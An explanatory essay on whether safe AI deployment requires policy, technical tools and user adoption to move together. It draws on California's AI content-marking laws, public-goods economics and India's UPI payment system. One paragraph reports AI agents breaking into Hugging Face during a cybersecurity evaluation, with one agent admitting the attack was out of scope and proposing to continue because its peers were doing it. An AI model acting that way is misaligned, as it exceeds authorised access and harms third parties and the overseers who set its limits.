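# Whether safe AI deployment needs policy, technology and users to move together, and whether multi-stakeholder governance works

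## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Officials, companies and researchers often argue that powerful artificial intelligence (AI) can be widely used safely only if three things are in place together: a government that intends to make it safe, technical tools that carry out that intention, and developers, businesses and users who adopt the tools. This is the convergence claim. They usually also argue that the way to align the three is to bring governments, companies, civil society and experts into one process. These are separate arguments and need different evidence.

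### A mark that users never see

California's rules on AI-made pictures, video and sound show how policy, technology and users can fail to move together. *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarizes the state's plan in three steps: label AI-made content as fake, label a large part of genuine content as real, and display both labels prominently online. In 2024 the legislature passed the AI Transparency Act, which requires companies that offer generative AI systems to embed a hidden, machine-readable mark in the systems' output. The mark identifies the company, the system and the time of creation. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, this requirement took effect on 2 August 2026.

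Tools for marking content already existed. The best-known is Content Credentials, a signed record of where a file came from and what has happened to it since, which uses the standard of an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Yet when the Washington Post posted a video with this record on eight social platforms, in a test reproduced by the AI Incident Database, none of them kept the record. This broke no Californian rule at the time. An amending law, *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), available in AGORA, requires large platforms to detect such marks, show them to users and not knowingly strip them, but only from 1 January 2027.

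Policy intent is a government's stated goal, with the laws, money and enforcement that back it. California has the goal, a statute and a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day in breach counts as a new violation. Technical infrastructure is the standards, tests, software and shared systems that put a safety rule into effect. Here it is the hidden mark, the standard that sets its format and the free tool anyone can use to check a file. The ecosystem, which was the part that failed in the Post's test, is the developers, deployers (businesses or public bodies that put an AI system to use), auditors, platforms and users who must adopt a safeguard before it has any effect.

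Some writers use "ecosystem" more broadly. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Safe Models*, for example, includes a deployment's infrastructure, legal setting and institutions. This broader meaning makes the convergence claim nearly empty, because an ecosystem would already contain the other two elements. The claim can be tested only with the narrower meaning, which allows one element to be missing while the others are present.

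All three can also be present and still not fit together. Under the 2025 amendment, platforms must read marks only if they follow widely adopted standards. Senator Becker, who wrote both the 2024 Act and SB 1000, the 2026 bill to revise it, told the Assembly committee that the original Act did not hold AI companies to the same standards. (TechInformed lists conformity with accepted industry standards among the Act's original duties, so the gap may have been narrower than Becker suggested.) If he was right, a company could lawfully mark every image and a platform could lawfully read every standard mark, yet the user could still see nothing. SB 1000 took effect on 30 September 2026 and requires marks that comply or interoperate with recognised industry standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

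The same mismatch occurs among voluntary adopters. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, by the press-industry standards body IPTC, reports that Instagram seems to read IPTC's embedded photo data and ignore C2PA's, while LinkedIn does the reverse. Since this happened even though both platforms had adopted something, the convergence claim has to mean that policy, technology and users work with one another, not just that each is in place.

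### What has to be in place, and how to get there

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, makes the strongest claim that everyone must be involved. It calls the broad participation of multiple stakeholders "a necessary condition" for governing AI. The reasoning is that each party has something the others lack: governments have regulatory power, companies have technical knowledge, researchers have the means of independent assessment, and the public has a say over values. This is a good reason to think a government needs what companies know, but a weaker reason to think companies must help write the rules, since a government can also hire experts or compel disclosure.

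A state can, in principle, align policy, technology and users by command. China has required platforms to review and label AI content since September 2025, according to the trade publication Indicator's guide to AI labels. The rule shows a route to alignment that depends on obedience and does not require shared decision-making, though its existence does not prove that platforms obey it.

In the opposite case, a process includes everybody but does not align what they do. The Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations gathering, brings governments, companies, civil society, engineers and academics together on an equal footing. *Multistakeholder Approaches to AI Governance in Geneva* (Abifadel, Djima and Hamilton, 2025) gives limited tangible outcomes as the main lesson from the Forum's record. The Forum's founders gave it no power to take decisions, so it would be unfair to call it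 a failure, but a meeting of all the parties can clearly end without a law, a tool or a change in anyone's conduct.

### What counts as a multi-stakeholder process

A multi-stakeholder process is rule-making or oversight in which companies, governments, civil society and experts all take part, which means sharing in the decisions. In an ordinary public consultation, a government writes a draft, collects comments and then decides alone. SB 1000 went through something like a consultation, in which comments had considerable influence but the legislature kept the decision. The advocacy group Disability Rights California objected that compulsory marks on synthetic voices would misdescribe the speech of people who talk through AI tools, and the enacted law exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029.

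In industry self-regulation, by contrast, companies write their own rules. C2PA is close to this type, although its members include news organisations as well as chipmakers, camera manufacturers and AI companies. States decide the terms of treaties. Under the 1992 United Nations climate convention, for instance, 198 parties decide by consensus, and companies or campaigners can lobby them but cannot vote.

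These distinctions are unclear in practice. In a student research project in partnership with Microsoft, Abifadel and colleagues interviewed 20 AI specialists, most based in Geneva, and found no agreement on whether companies and civil society should be advisers or co-authors. Only one of the 20 worked in the private sector, so the interviews are a poor guide to what companies want. In any given case, it helps to ask whether the outside parties could change or block the text or only comment on it.

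Multi-stakeholder governance grew mainly out of internet governance and the sustainability schemes of the 1990s and 2000s. The World Summit on the Information Society adopted a declaration and a plan of action in Geneva in 2003 that gave non-state parties a formal role, and the Internet Governance Forum followed in 2006. In the sustainability schemes, companies and campaign groups agreed on standards for products such as timber, fish and palm oil. These schemes fit the definition only loosely because governments mostly did not take part.

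### Three strengths of "precondition"

Calling the three elements a precondition of safe deployment can mean three things. If they are strictly necessary, a deployment missing one of them has zero chance of being safe. If they are necessary in practice, that chance is close to zero under realistic conditions. If they merely help, the chance is lower than it would be with all three in place, but could still be fairly high.

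One well-documented case of safe deployment without one of the three elements would refute strict necessity. For example, deployment would be safe without policy intent if AI companies and platforms labelled synthetic video because advertisers insisted on it, no government had asked for this, and deception stayed low. Failures are much less informative. Strict necessity and the weaker readings both predict that a labelling scheme will collapse if platforms strip the marks. Harm that occurs when law, tools and adoption are all present does not refute strict necessity, because it shows only that the three elements are not sufficient.

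This test works only if its terms are defined beforehand. Almost every success involves somebody adopting something, so an advocate looking back at one will find an "ecosystem" in it. "Safe" also needs a stated limit on harm, since every widely used technology causes some.

The claim that all three elements are necessary in practice can survive an occasional exception. Repeated successes without one of them would count against it if they occurred under conditions like those of powerful AI: rapid technical change, distribution across borders and very large numbers of users. A success in a slow-moving industry inside one country would count for less. Some advocates use wording closer to this reading than to the strict one. Katy Knight, head of the Siegel Family Endowment, a foundation, holds that without independent means of evaluating AI systems, even well-designed regulations can become difficult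 to implement (Knight, in *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus*), which leaves room for exceptions.

To refute the weaker claim that policy, technology and users merely help, a researcher would have to compare deployments that had all three with deployments that lacked one, and find no difference in harm. The claim would also fail, at least as advice, if waiting for a missing element did more harm than the element prevented.

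For a government, the choice of reading matters most for timing. If all three elements are strictly necessary, it should hold a system back until the last one is ready. If they merely help, it can begin with whatever exists and add the rest later. California is closer to the second approach, with duties starting in 2026 for AI companies, 2027 for platforms and 2028 for makers of cameras and other recording devices. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), the staggered dates allow the ecosystem to evolve while AI companies develop good practice. Until the platforms' duties begin, however, they are free to discard the marks that AI companies add.

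### Output, outcome and impact

Any of these tests needs a measure of what a process achieved. Outputs are what the process produces, outcomes are what the parties then do differently, and impact is whether harm falls as a result. For AI-made media, the outputs are the statute, the technical standard and the checking tool. The outcomes are AI companies embedding marks and platforms displaying them. The impact would be fewer people defrauded, humiliated or misled.

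Each step can fail separately. After Indicator found that five platforms had correctly labelled only about a third of its test posts, the communications scholar Claire Wardle warned against assuming that something works because it has launched. Knight similarly wants people to judge the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance by the durable mechanisms it leaves behind, not by the strength of its declaration. That test is stricter than counting signatures, but a network of regulators or a testing centre is still only an output until some regulator or company acts differently because of it.

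Full compliance might not reduce harm much either. The harms that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites as reasons for the Californian law include a fraud in Hong Kong that cost a company $25.6 million, after a video call on which everyone except the victim was fake. The platform duties in AGORA's text cover social media, file sharing, mass messaging and search engines, so they probably would not have required a label on that call. The committee also cites schoolboys who made and shared fake nude pictures of their classmates. Labelling such a picture as synthetic does little to help the girl it depicts.

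Most evidence on AI governance covers outputs and outcomes rather than harm, largely for practical reasons. Outputs such as published texts are public and dated, and a journalist can measure an outcome with a few hundred test posts. Harm is more difficult to measure because it tends to appear later, many victims never report it, companies hold much of the relevant data, and the gravest harms are so rare that several years without one would prove little. The totals that do exist are hard to interpret. The World Internet Conference reports that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, based on data from a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Use of AI and press attention to it also grew enormously over those years, so the count could have risen twentyfold even if the average deployment became safer.

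### The missing comparison

Even a perfect measure of harm would not show what would have happened without the process. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a second audit, found that four of the five platforms labelled a larger share of AI content than they had in October 2025. Cooperation inside C2PA may have caused the increase, but so may the laws then approaching in California, the European Union and elsewhere, embarrassment over the first audit, or routine engineering work that would have happened anyway. The audit had no comparison group of similar platforms unaffected by these influences, and such a group would be hard to find.

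Staggered deadlines offer a partial substitute. *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), a guide by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, explains that the European Union's AI Act has required providers of new generative systems to mark their output since 2 August 2026, while providers of systems already on the market have until 2 December. For those four months the requirement applies only to new systems, so a gap in marking between the two groups would be some evidence that the law had an effect. The evidence would be imperfect because a company with both an old system and a new one may mark the output of both from the start, and the comparison would then understate the law's effect.

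Voluntary processes are harder to assess because companies choose whether to join, and careful companies are probably more likely to join. If members later behave better than non-members, the process may have improved them, or they may have been better all along. Researchers can compare how the same companies behaved before and after joining, or study companies that joined only under pressure from customers or regulators. They can also study processes that broke down halfway to see what the parties did after cooperation ended.

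## The argument for joint action and the objections to it

The convergence claim rests on an argument in four steps:

1. Harm arises from the way people use an AI system, and not only from the model inside it.
2. No single actor controls every stage of use, from training the model to acting on its output.
3. A safeguard at one stage fails if the next stage ignores it.
4. The stages must therefore be aligned, which means that policy, technology and users have to work together.

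### Where harm arises

Sociotechnical researchers, who study a technology together with the people and institutions around it, have done most to defend the first premise. Ludovic Terren, writing in Tech Policy Press, gives the example of social media recommender systems, which keep users engaged, as their designers intended, but amplify polarisation and misinformation in doing so. His other example is a hiring tool that ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges. Terren blames the lack of oversight where employers used it. The recommender systems are a clearer example, because the hiring tool had learned its bias from past hiring decisions, and one could fairly call that a fault in the model.

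*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists that Mozilla and Columbia University organised. It describes a growing recognition that safety is a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model. One of its cases is speech-to-text software that doctors use to transcribe consultations, which has put racial comments and imaginary treatments into patients' records. The model's error can affect a patient's care only if a clinic files the transcript unchecked.

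Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, goes further, arguing that systems that behave well separately can do harm together. (In AI research, "alignment" means getting a system to act as people intend, not coordinating policy, technology and users.) He cites an experiment in which Shen and colleagues used models trained to follow a set of ethical principles. Groups of AI agents built from these models met business goals more effectively than single agents but scored worse on ethics. Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites on this point showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

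Some harm arises before a system has any users. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Großmann quotes a message in which one agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and proposed continuing because its peers were doing it. No customer took part, so customers could not have prevented the attack by adopting safeguards better. The attack does not refute the first premise, which is only that models are not the sole source of harm, but that premise gives no reason to expect most of the gravest harm to come from use.

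### Who controls the stages

The second premise has wide support, including from companies that might prefer less oversight. OpenAI's head of global affairs writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that no company, industry or government can meet the challenge alone (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that companies lack classified intelligence, secure government computing and the state's expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Governments do not build the products, and François and colleagues point out that the developers who turn models into applications often take the final step in putting a safeguard into practice. This matters most with open models, which anyone can download and run, because developers who use them often have to find and add content filters themselves. Most closed models have such filters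 built in.

National borders divide control further. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that competition worsens the division, because an institution may favour stronger safeguards but fear falling behind others that move faster.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) argues for joint action by analogy with cybersecurity, calling for an "AI resilience ecosystem". It says that protecting the internet took a whole field of software, encryption protocols, standards, monitoring systems and emergency response teams, not a single policy or company, and that this field reduced the risk to a level society could live with. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay for the OpenAI Foundation, makes the same argument from electricity, which caused fires and killed workers and bystanders after Edison's power station began to light Manhattan in 1882. Insulated wires, circuit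 breakers, electrical codes and independent testing bodies eventually made it safe. India's government makes a version of the argument that calls for building legal requirements into the technical design of AI systems.

These histories are good evidence that many kinds of protection help, but they give little reason to think a society must have them all in place before using a technology, because people used the internet and electricity for years while protections were still being developed. Zaremba answers that societies have less time to adapt to AI, which is changing within years, whereas resilience to fire took millennia and resilience to electricity took decades.

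### When a safeguard fails down the line

The third premise is true of safeguards that pass information along, such as California's hidden marks, which achieve nothing if platforms discard them. But it does not hold for safeguards that work as barriers. Lehane, for example, endorses a Californian bill that would make gene-synthesis companies follow federal screening standards. A company that refuses to make a dangerous pathogen's DNA for a customer stops that customer even if the AI model that helped design the DNA had no safeguards.

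So the conclusion does not follow for every safeguard. It depends on how the elements combine, and a small invented example makes the differences visible. Suppose that an assessor gives a country's preparations for using AI in hospitals three scores between 0 and 1. Policy gets 0.9, because there is a good law with money behind it. Technology also gets 0.9, because the tests and monitoring tools work. The ecosystem gets only 0.3, because few hospitals use the tools. There are several ways to turn these into one score for safety:

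| Rule | Score at the start | Policy raised to 1.0 | Ecosystem raised to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link (the minimum) | 0.3 | 0.3 (no gain) | 0.4 (gain of 0.1) |
| Product (multiply the three) | 0.243 | 0.27 (gain of 0.027) | 0.324 (gain of 0.081) |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.733 (gain of 0.033) | 0.733 (gain of 0.033) |
| Best shot (the maximum) | 0.9 | 1.0 (gain of 0.1) | 0.9 (no gain) |

The same country is in serious trouble under the first two rules and fairly safe under the last. The rule also changes where the country should direct its effort. Under the weakest-link rule, a better law does not help until more hospitals use the tools. Under the product rule, a better law helps, but the same improvement in adoption helps three times as much. Under the average, improving any element helps equally, and under the best-shot rule the government should perfect the law and ignore the hospitals.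 The convergence claim therefore depends on the weakest-link rule or something close to the product rule.

The product can be read as a probability. If each score is the chance that one element works, and the elements fail independently, the chance that all three work is 0.243. If they tend to fail together, this chance is higher, but it cannot exceed 0.3, the lowest of the three scores. Where any one working element is enough to prevent harm, as with a series of barriers, harm occurs only if all three fail. If failures are independent, the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.007, so the same scores give a 0.993 chance of safety instead of 0.243.

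The terms "weakest link" and "best shot" come from the economics of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good equals the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that other rules matter in practice. The weakest-link rule tends to apply where each person can veto the total, as when each is responsible for one link of a chain. Where anybody's effort might win a single, overwhelmingly important prize, the best-shot rule tends to apply.

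Many real cases probably lie in between. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, describes a family of rules that rank the contributions from smallest to largest and give the smallest the most weight. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the hospital example scores 0.54. Raising the ecosystem to 0.4 adds 0.06, while raising policy to 1.0 adds 0.01. An advocate of joint action needs to show only that the weakest element counts for much more than the others, even if safety is not a pure weakest-link problem.

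Hirshleifer compared contributions of one kind from different people, so applying his rules to policy, technology and users is an analogy. Taking the minimum also makes sense only if a score of 0.3 for adoption is as bad as 0.3 for a law, and it is hard to see how anyone would build a scale that guaranteed this. The example illustrates the argument's assumptions but can't be used to measure a real country's safety.

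### Which AI risks fit which rule

Catastrophic misuse looks like a weakest-link problem among developers. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, warns that a single actor who used AI to make and deploy biological weapons could cause global devastation. If nine developers prevent such help and the tenth provides it, the nine have achieved little. But an attacker also needs equipment and materials, and failing to get any one of these may stop the attack. Biological misuse can therefore follow the weakest-link rule among companies that do the same job and something closer to the best-shot rule among successive barriers.

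Safety research is the clearest best-shot case. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model and publishes it, everyone can use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that competitors should share some safety advances because these offer little competitive edge, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety information. However, the method helps only where developers adopt it, so the weakest-link rule may apply again at that stage.

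Protection against smaller, widespread harms depends more on the sum or average of everyone's efforts. Each employer that corrects a biased hiring tool reduces discrimination, whatever other employers do. A government can therefore make steady progress against these harms with partial adoption, and the case for getting everyone to move at once is weak.

The rule also affects how hard it is to get people to cooperate. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* argues that cooperation is the most rational choice because no country can meet global challenges alone. That reason is not enough, since each country may do better still by leaving the work to others. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) groups AI governance with overused commons, arms races and bank runs, and notes that without a coercive mechanism such as taxation, people supply too little of a public good or none.

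Hirshleifer concluded that the weakest-link rule considerably reduces the shortfall in contributions, because a party whose low effort would hurt everyone, itself included, has less reason to leave the work to others. He also concluded that the best-shot rule makes the shortfall worse. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found strong support for this pattern when people contributed one after another.

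Parties that depend on one another's effort can still settle at a low level of it. The economist Hal Varian models this problem for computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Each party's payoff is the value it puts on a working system, multiplied by the chance that the system works, minus the cost of its own effort. Under the weakest-link rule, a party will match the others' effort only up to the level it wants for itself. If one developer would choose a level of care of 0.8 and another 0.5, they can settle at 0.5, but they can also settle at 0.2 or zero, because neither gains by moving up alone.

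In this model, the parties can move from 0.2 to 0.5 by agreeing on a standard, and they need no penalties to stay there. They cannot reach 0.8 by talking, because the second developer does not want it enough. Getting there takes a legal duty, a payment or pressure from customers. Varian also shows that when costs differ, adding parties makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom care is very expensive.

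### A few control points

That last result supports the case for regulating a few companies rather than getting everyone to act together. A small number of manufacturers make advanced AI chips, and few companies train the most capable models. If most of the danger depends on these companies, a government can concentrate on them. Lehane takes this view of developers, arguing that mandatory federal safety requirements should apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and spare startups and researchers who work far from the frontier.

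Even a single control point needs more than a law, though. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's own proposal for federal rules and finds that its most important requirements depend on things that do not yet exist, including methods for evaluating severe risks and a body of certified assessors. Policy would then be ahead of both the technology and the institutions needed to apply it. Relying on developers' own rules has a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that companies' safety frameworks have become fuller but still have "weak teeth", since they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clarity about who decides.

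*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that because the supply chain for hardware such as chips is global, checking compliance with an agreement will probably also require several countries to work together.

Control points may also become less effective. Lehane himself expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier and become broadly available. The case for control points therefore holds for dangers that only the most capable models pose, and only while few companies can build them. It doesn't apply to recommender systems or hiring tools, which can do harm without a frontier model.

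### Waiting as an excuse

Waiting until policy, technology and users are all ready can become a reason to do nothing. Großmann warns of a similar risk with technical alignment, where waiting for a solution, which may never come, could delay measures that people already need. Lehane also wants action before policy is perfect and says that the greater danger is waiting too long to take a first step.

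The argument that safe deployment still lacks a necessary element can support delaying either deployment or regulation, with different consequences. If a hospital holds back an AI system until its staff can check the output, patients avoid the risk but lose the benefit for a while. The public carries the risk if a government delays rules while companies continue to deploy. In its 2025 note, OpenAI called the resilience ecosystem essential but also said that almost all deployments of then-current AI should face minimal additional regulatory burdens, because AI at roughly that level of capability should spread everywhere. By September 2026, Lehane was asking Congress for mandatory safety requirements and endorsing some state bills that the company had previously declined to endorse.

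The weakest-link rule identifies which element a government should work on first, and that work can start at once, so the rule is no reason to delay making rules. Passing laws in the wrong order is still risky. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises OpenAI's proposal for compressing a task of several years into single sentences. A law that requires certified assessors before any exist will either go unenforced or stop every release, neither of which its supporters want. A legislature can avoid this by funding the assessors first and staggering the deadlines, as California did.

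### Industry influence

Wide participation also gives companies a chance to weaken the rules. Political scientists call it regulatory capture when a regulator, or a process for writing rules, comes to serve the industry it should control. If a process works by consensus, each participant has a veto, which is Hirshleifer's condition for the weakest-link rule. The final text can then be no stricter than the least willing participant will accept. Capture does not require bad faith, because a company's veto has the same effect even if the company sincerely believes that a proposed test is useless.

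Evidence from inside AI companies gives some support to this worry. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared what guidance on responsible AI recommends for companies with what practitioners report doing. They analysed 56 documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and civil society groups, but excluded guidance from private companies. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten. To capture actual experience, they asked respondents to base most of their answers on one system they had worked on.

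The guidance presents involvement largely as a way to shift power. Of the 29 organisations, 26 expected it to rebalance decisions towards the people whom AI systems affect. Practitioners had more commercial reasons. Some 58% wanted to understand stakeholders' needs and 48% wanted to improve usability, while only 11% wanted to give affected people a say. Although 28% said that their system affected the general public, only 4% involved the public. Similarly, 32% said that it affected people who do not use it, but only 11% involved them. Kallina and colleagues found that teams were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it.

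Outsiders also had limited influence because they mostly tried out prototypes after management had decided what the system was for. None of the ten interviewees described setting a system's objectives with its users or affected people, and eight said that commercial interests could conflict with the findings of such consultation. One had identified significant risks to a vulnerable group and found that management worried only about bad press.

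The researchers recruited most respondents through a paid survey platform and the rest through their own online networks, and the group was mainly male and based in Britain. The recruitment text mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who care about it, and ordinary practice may be worse than the figures suggest. A more important limitation is that the study concerns product development, not rule-making. It suggests that when companies choose whom to consult, they choose people who matter to revenue, but it cannot show that companies weaken regulation. To test that directly, a researcher would have to compare drafts of a rule before and after companies commented and judge which changes corrected technical errors and which merely lowered the requirement.

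Excluding companies from the process might not reduce their influence much, since Lehane says that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules today. Kallina and colleagues propose that practitioners help write guidance by explaining practical constraints, while civil society groups get real power and the guidance is not weakened to suit commercial interests. They also recommend legal duties, since the 28% of respondents who named legal requirements as a motive ranked them high among their reasons. A government can go further by letting companies give evidence without giving them a veto.

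### Binding limits or a halt

Some critics think cooperation is the wrong focus. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that even a company that wants to cooperate cannot credibly promise to maintain its safety standards without outside enforcement, because its competitors know it may change its mind under pressure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI, goes much further. In a passage that Großmann quotes, it calls for a complete stop to AI development until researchers have solved the alignment problem.

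The point about credible promises is a strong objection to voluntary schemes, but it does not refute the convergence claim. Policy intent includes binding law, and a process that includes companies can produce a statute. Companies paused some of their work in 2026 although no law required it, so voluntary restraint is possible, but a pause that a company can end at any time gives its rivals little assurance.

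A halt would need joint action more than almost any other policy, because one country or company that secretly continued could undo it. The others would need some way to detect the breach. A signed agreement would not settle the matter for long either, because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* observes, elections often bring in leaders who put competitiveness ahead of earlier safety agreements. Großmann objects that a halt until alignment is solved presumes that someone can solve it once and for all, whereas he thinks new risks will keep emerging from the way AI systems interact with society. Supporters could answer that a long halt is still better than extinction. That dispute is about how likely catastrophe is, and no rule for combining policy, technology and users can resolve it.

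### Markets and liability

Others would leave AI safety to customers and courts. Companies lose sales if their products are unsafe and pay damages if they injure people, so they have reasons to be careful even without joint governance. This argument has some merit. François and colleagues observe that where regulation is absent or still changing, fear for their reputation often drives developers to adopt safety measures. But customers mainly punish harm that they can see and that affects them, and a hiring tool's customers are employers, not the applicants it rejects.

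Varian shows that the right kind of liability also depends on how efforts combine. Where total effort counts, strict liability produces the right amount of care in Varian's simple model. Under this rule, the party that can prevent failure most cheaply pays for every failure, whether or not it was careless. Strict liability does not generally work under the weakest-link rule. If the AI developer must compensate a hospital in full for every failure, the hospital has no financial reason to check the system's output, and the developer's care is wasted.

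Varian's solution is a negligence rule. The court sets a standard of due care, and a party that falls short of it pays for the failure. If the standard is right, each party does best by meeting it as long as the other does, and each knows what to expect of the other. For AI, however, judges are unlikely to work out what due care means for a developer, a hospital and a doctor without technical standards and expert evidence. So liability can replace some regulation, but it still needs much of the technical infrastructure that proponents of the convergence claim call for. Liability is also weakest against the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

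## India's payment system and its plan for AI

India's government plans to build legal requirements into AI systems, which it calls a techno-legal approach, and it points to two systems that it thinks already work this way. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) lets people pay each other and shops directly from their bank accounts, and Aadhaar gives residents an identity number tied to their fingerprints and iris scans. Both are digital public infrastructure, meaning shared digital systems for identity, payment or data exchange on which public bodies and firms build services. In the foreword to *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh et al., 2025), S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's information technology ministry, calls the past decade of such platforms a globally replicable model.

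### How one payment works

Suppose a shopper buys a phone for Rs 5,000 by scanning the shop's QR code with a payment app.

1. The app reads the shop's payment address from the code. The shopper confirms the amount and enters a PIN.
2. The app's partner bank sends the request to a central switch, which the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs.
3. The switch looks up the account behind the shop's payment address and asks the shopper's bank for the money.
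4. The shopper's bank checks the PIN and the balance, then takes Rs 5,000 from the account.
5. The switch instructs the shop's bank to credit the shop, and both sides receive a confirmation, usually within seconds.

The money moves from the customer's bank account to the shopkeeper's, and the app never holds it, as Jagran Josh's *UPI MDR Rules 2026* (2026) describes. Since every bank and app sends its requests in the same format, the shopper and the shop can use different banks and apps. No inspector has to enforce the rule that nobody may take money without the account holder's PIN, because a request with the wrong PIN fails.

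### Policy, shared software and users

UPI had all three elements: policy, technology and users. On the policy side, a 2007 law gives the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, power to authorise, regulate and supervise payment systems, according to RBI's *Payment System Report, December 2025* (2026). The RBI and the Indian Banks' Association created NPCI, which launched UPI in August 2016, according to Rediff's *UPI Transactions Moderate In November After Festive Season High* (2026). In January 2020 the government abolished UPI's merchant discount rate, the fee a shop pays to the banks and payment companies that handle a sale.

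The technical infrastructure is the switch and the common interface. It is open in that competing companies can build on it, but NPCI must admit them and they must follow its rules. Business Standard's *UPI volume grows 21% in November* (2026) gives NPCI's count of 758 connected banks in October 2026, up from 683 a year earlier. The ecosystem had about 731 million UPI QR codes at the end of 2025, according to the RBI, and has 450 million users, according to the head of PhonePe, the largest app.

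NPCI recorded 24.72 billion UPI payments in November 2026, worth Rs 31.13 trillion, down from a record 25.47 billion payments in October. Annual payments rose from 38.7 billion in 2021 to 228.3 billion in 2025, according to the RBI. In the first half of 2026, UPI carried 86.7% of India's payment transactions but only 9.6% of their value, according to ETV Bharat's *UPI Accounts For 86.7% Of India's Payment Transaction Volumes In H1 2026* (2026). Its share of value is low because people use it mainly for small sums.

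The RBI's report allows two rough comparisons to test whether the combination caused this growth. NPCI also runs an older instant-transfer system, the Immediate Payment Service, under the same central bank, but its volume rose only from 4.3 billion to 5.2 billion payments between 2021 and 2025. Transfers and shop payments that rely on Aadhaar went from 21 million to 23 million, even though the state had already built the identity system behind them. So official support and working software were not enough to produce mass adoption. The comparisons are imperfect, since people use the older service for larger transfers and UPI may have taken some of its customers. The RBI also credits the spread of smartphones, which would have helped any convenient payment app.

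UPI is weaker evidence for multi-stakeholder governance. Banks helped create NPCI, which operates UPI, and apps compete to offer payments through the system. But the government sets the main policies and NPCI sets the operating rules. Merchants and app companies mostly try to influence those decisions by lobbying.

### The dispute over merchant fees

The free service helped UPI spread, but somebody still had to pay for it. Business Today's *MDR on UPI likely to come into effect after UP elections* reports that Sameer Nigam, PhonePe's chief executive, puts the industry's cost of handling UPI payments at Rs 100–120 billion a year. This is about Rs 0.4 a payment at the volumes of early 2026. Nigam says government subsidies have not covered the industry's costs.

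In August 2026 Parliament changed the 2007 law to let the government modify the ban on fees, according to Outlook Business' *UPI emerges as dominant retail payment system*. The following month the government introduced a fee of 0.4% on merchant payments above Rs 2,000, capped at Rs 300. Free Press Journal's *Govt Introduces 0.4% MDR On Large UPI Merchant Payments* (2026) adds that small merchants who take up to Rs 100,000 a month through UPI QR codes are exempt. A larger shop would pay Rs 20 on the Rs 5,000 phone. The customer's bank would get Rs 8 of this, the payment gateway Rs 6 and the app Rs 4, according to the split reported in The Hitavada's *MDR on UPI transactions deferred No new date announced* (2026).

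The fee was to start on 15 October. Opposition politicians called it a tax, and two days beforehand NPCI postponed it until after the Diwali festival. More than a week after Diwali, the fee still had no start date, according to Business Today's *Why merchant to merchant transactions may be a key issue*, and some people expected a delay until after state elections in 2027. Distributors had asked the finance minister to exempt payments between businesses. If a customer, a retailer and a distributor all pay through UPI, the fee would apply three times to the same goods. An Indian School of Business survey of 722 street vendors found that nearly 70% paid suppliers more than Rs 2,000 at a time.

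A petitioner has also challenged the fee in the Supreme Court, which declined to suspend it while the case continues. Rediff's *Merchants barred from passing on UPI charges to customers* (2026) reports that NPCI told the court merchants may not pass the fee on to customers, and that banks and apps could lose access to UPI for violations. Losing access would be a strong penalty, but it is less clear how NPCI would detect a shop that raised its prices a little. NPCI says the fee applies too rarely to make such an increase worthwhile.

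### Two apps and a limit that keeps moving

In November 2020 NPCI ruled that no outside app should handle more than 30% of UPI payments, because a failure at a dominant app could disrupt payments across the country. It gave existing apps until the end of 2022 to comply, then extended the deadline twice, to 31 December 2026. Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline* (2026) puts PhonePe's share in October 2026 at 45.1% and Google Pay's at 31.9%. For both to meet the limit, 17% of all UPI payments, or more than four billion in October, would have to move to other apps.

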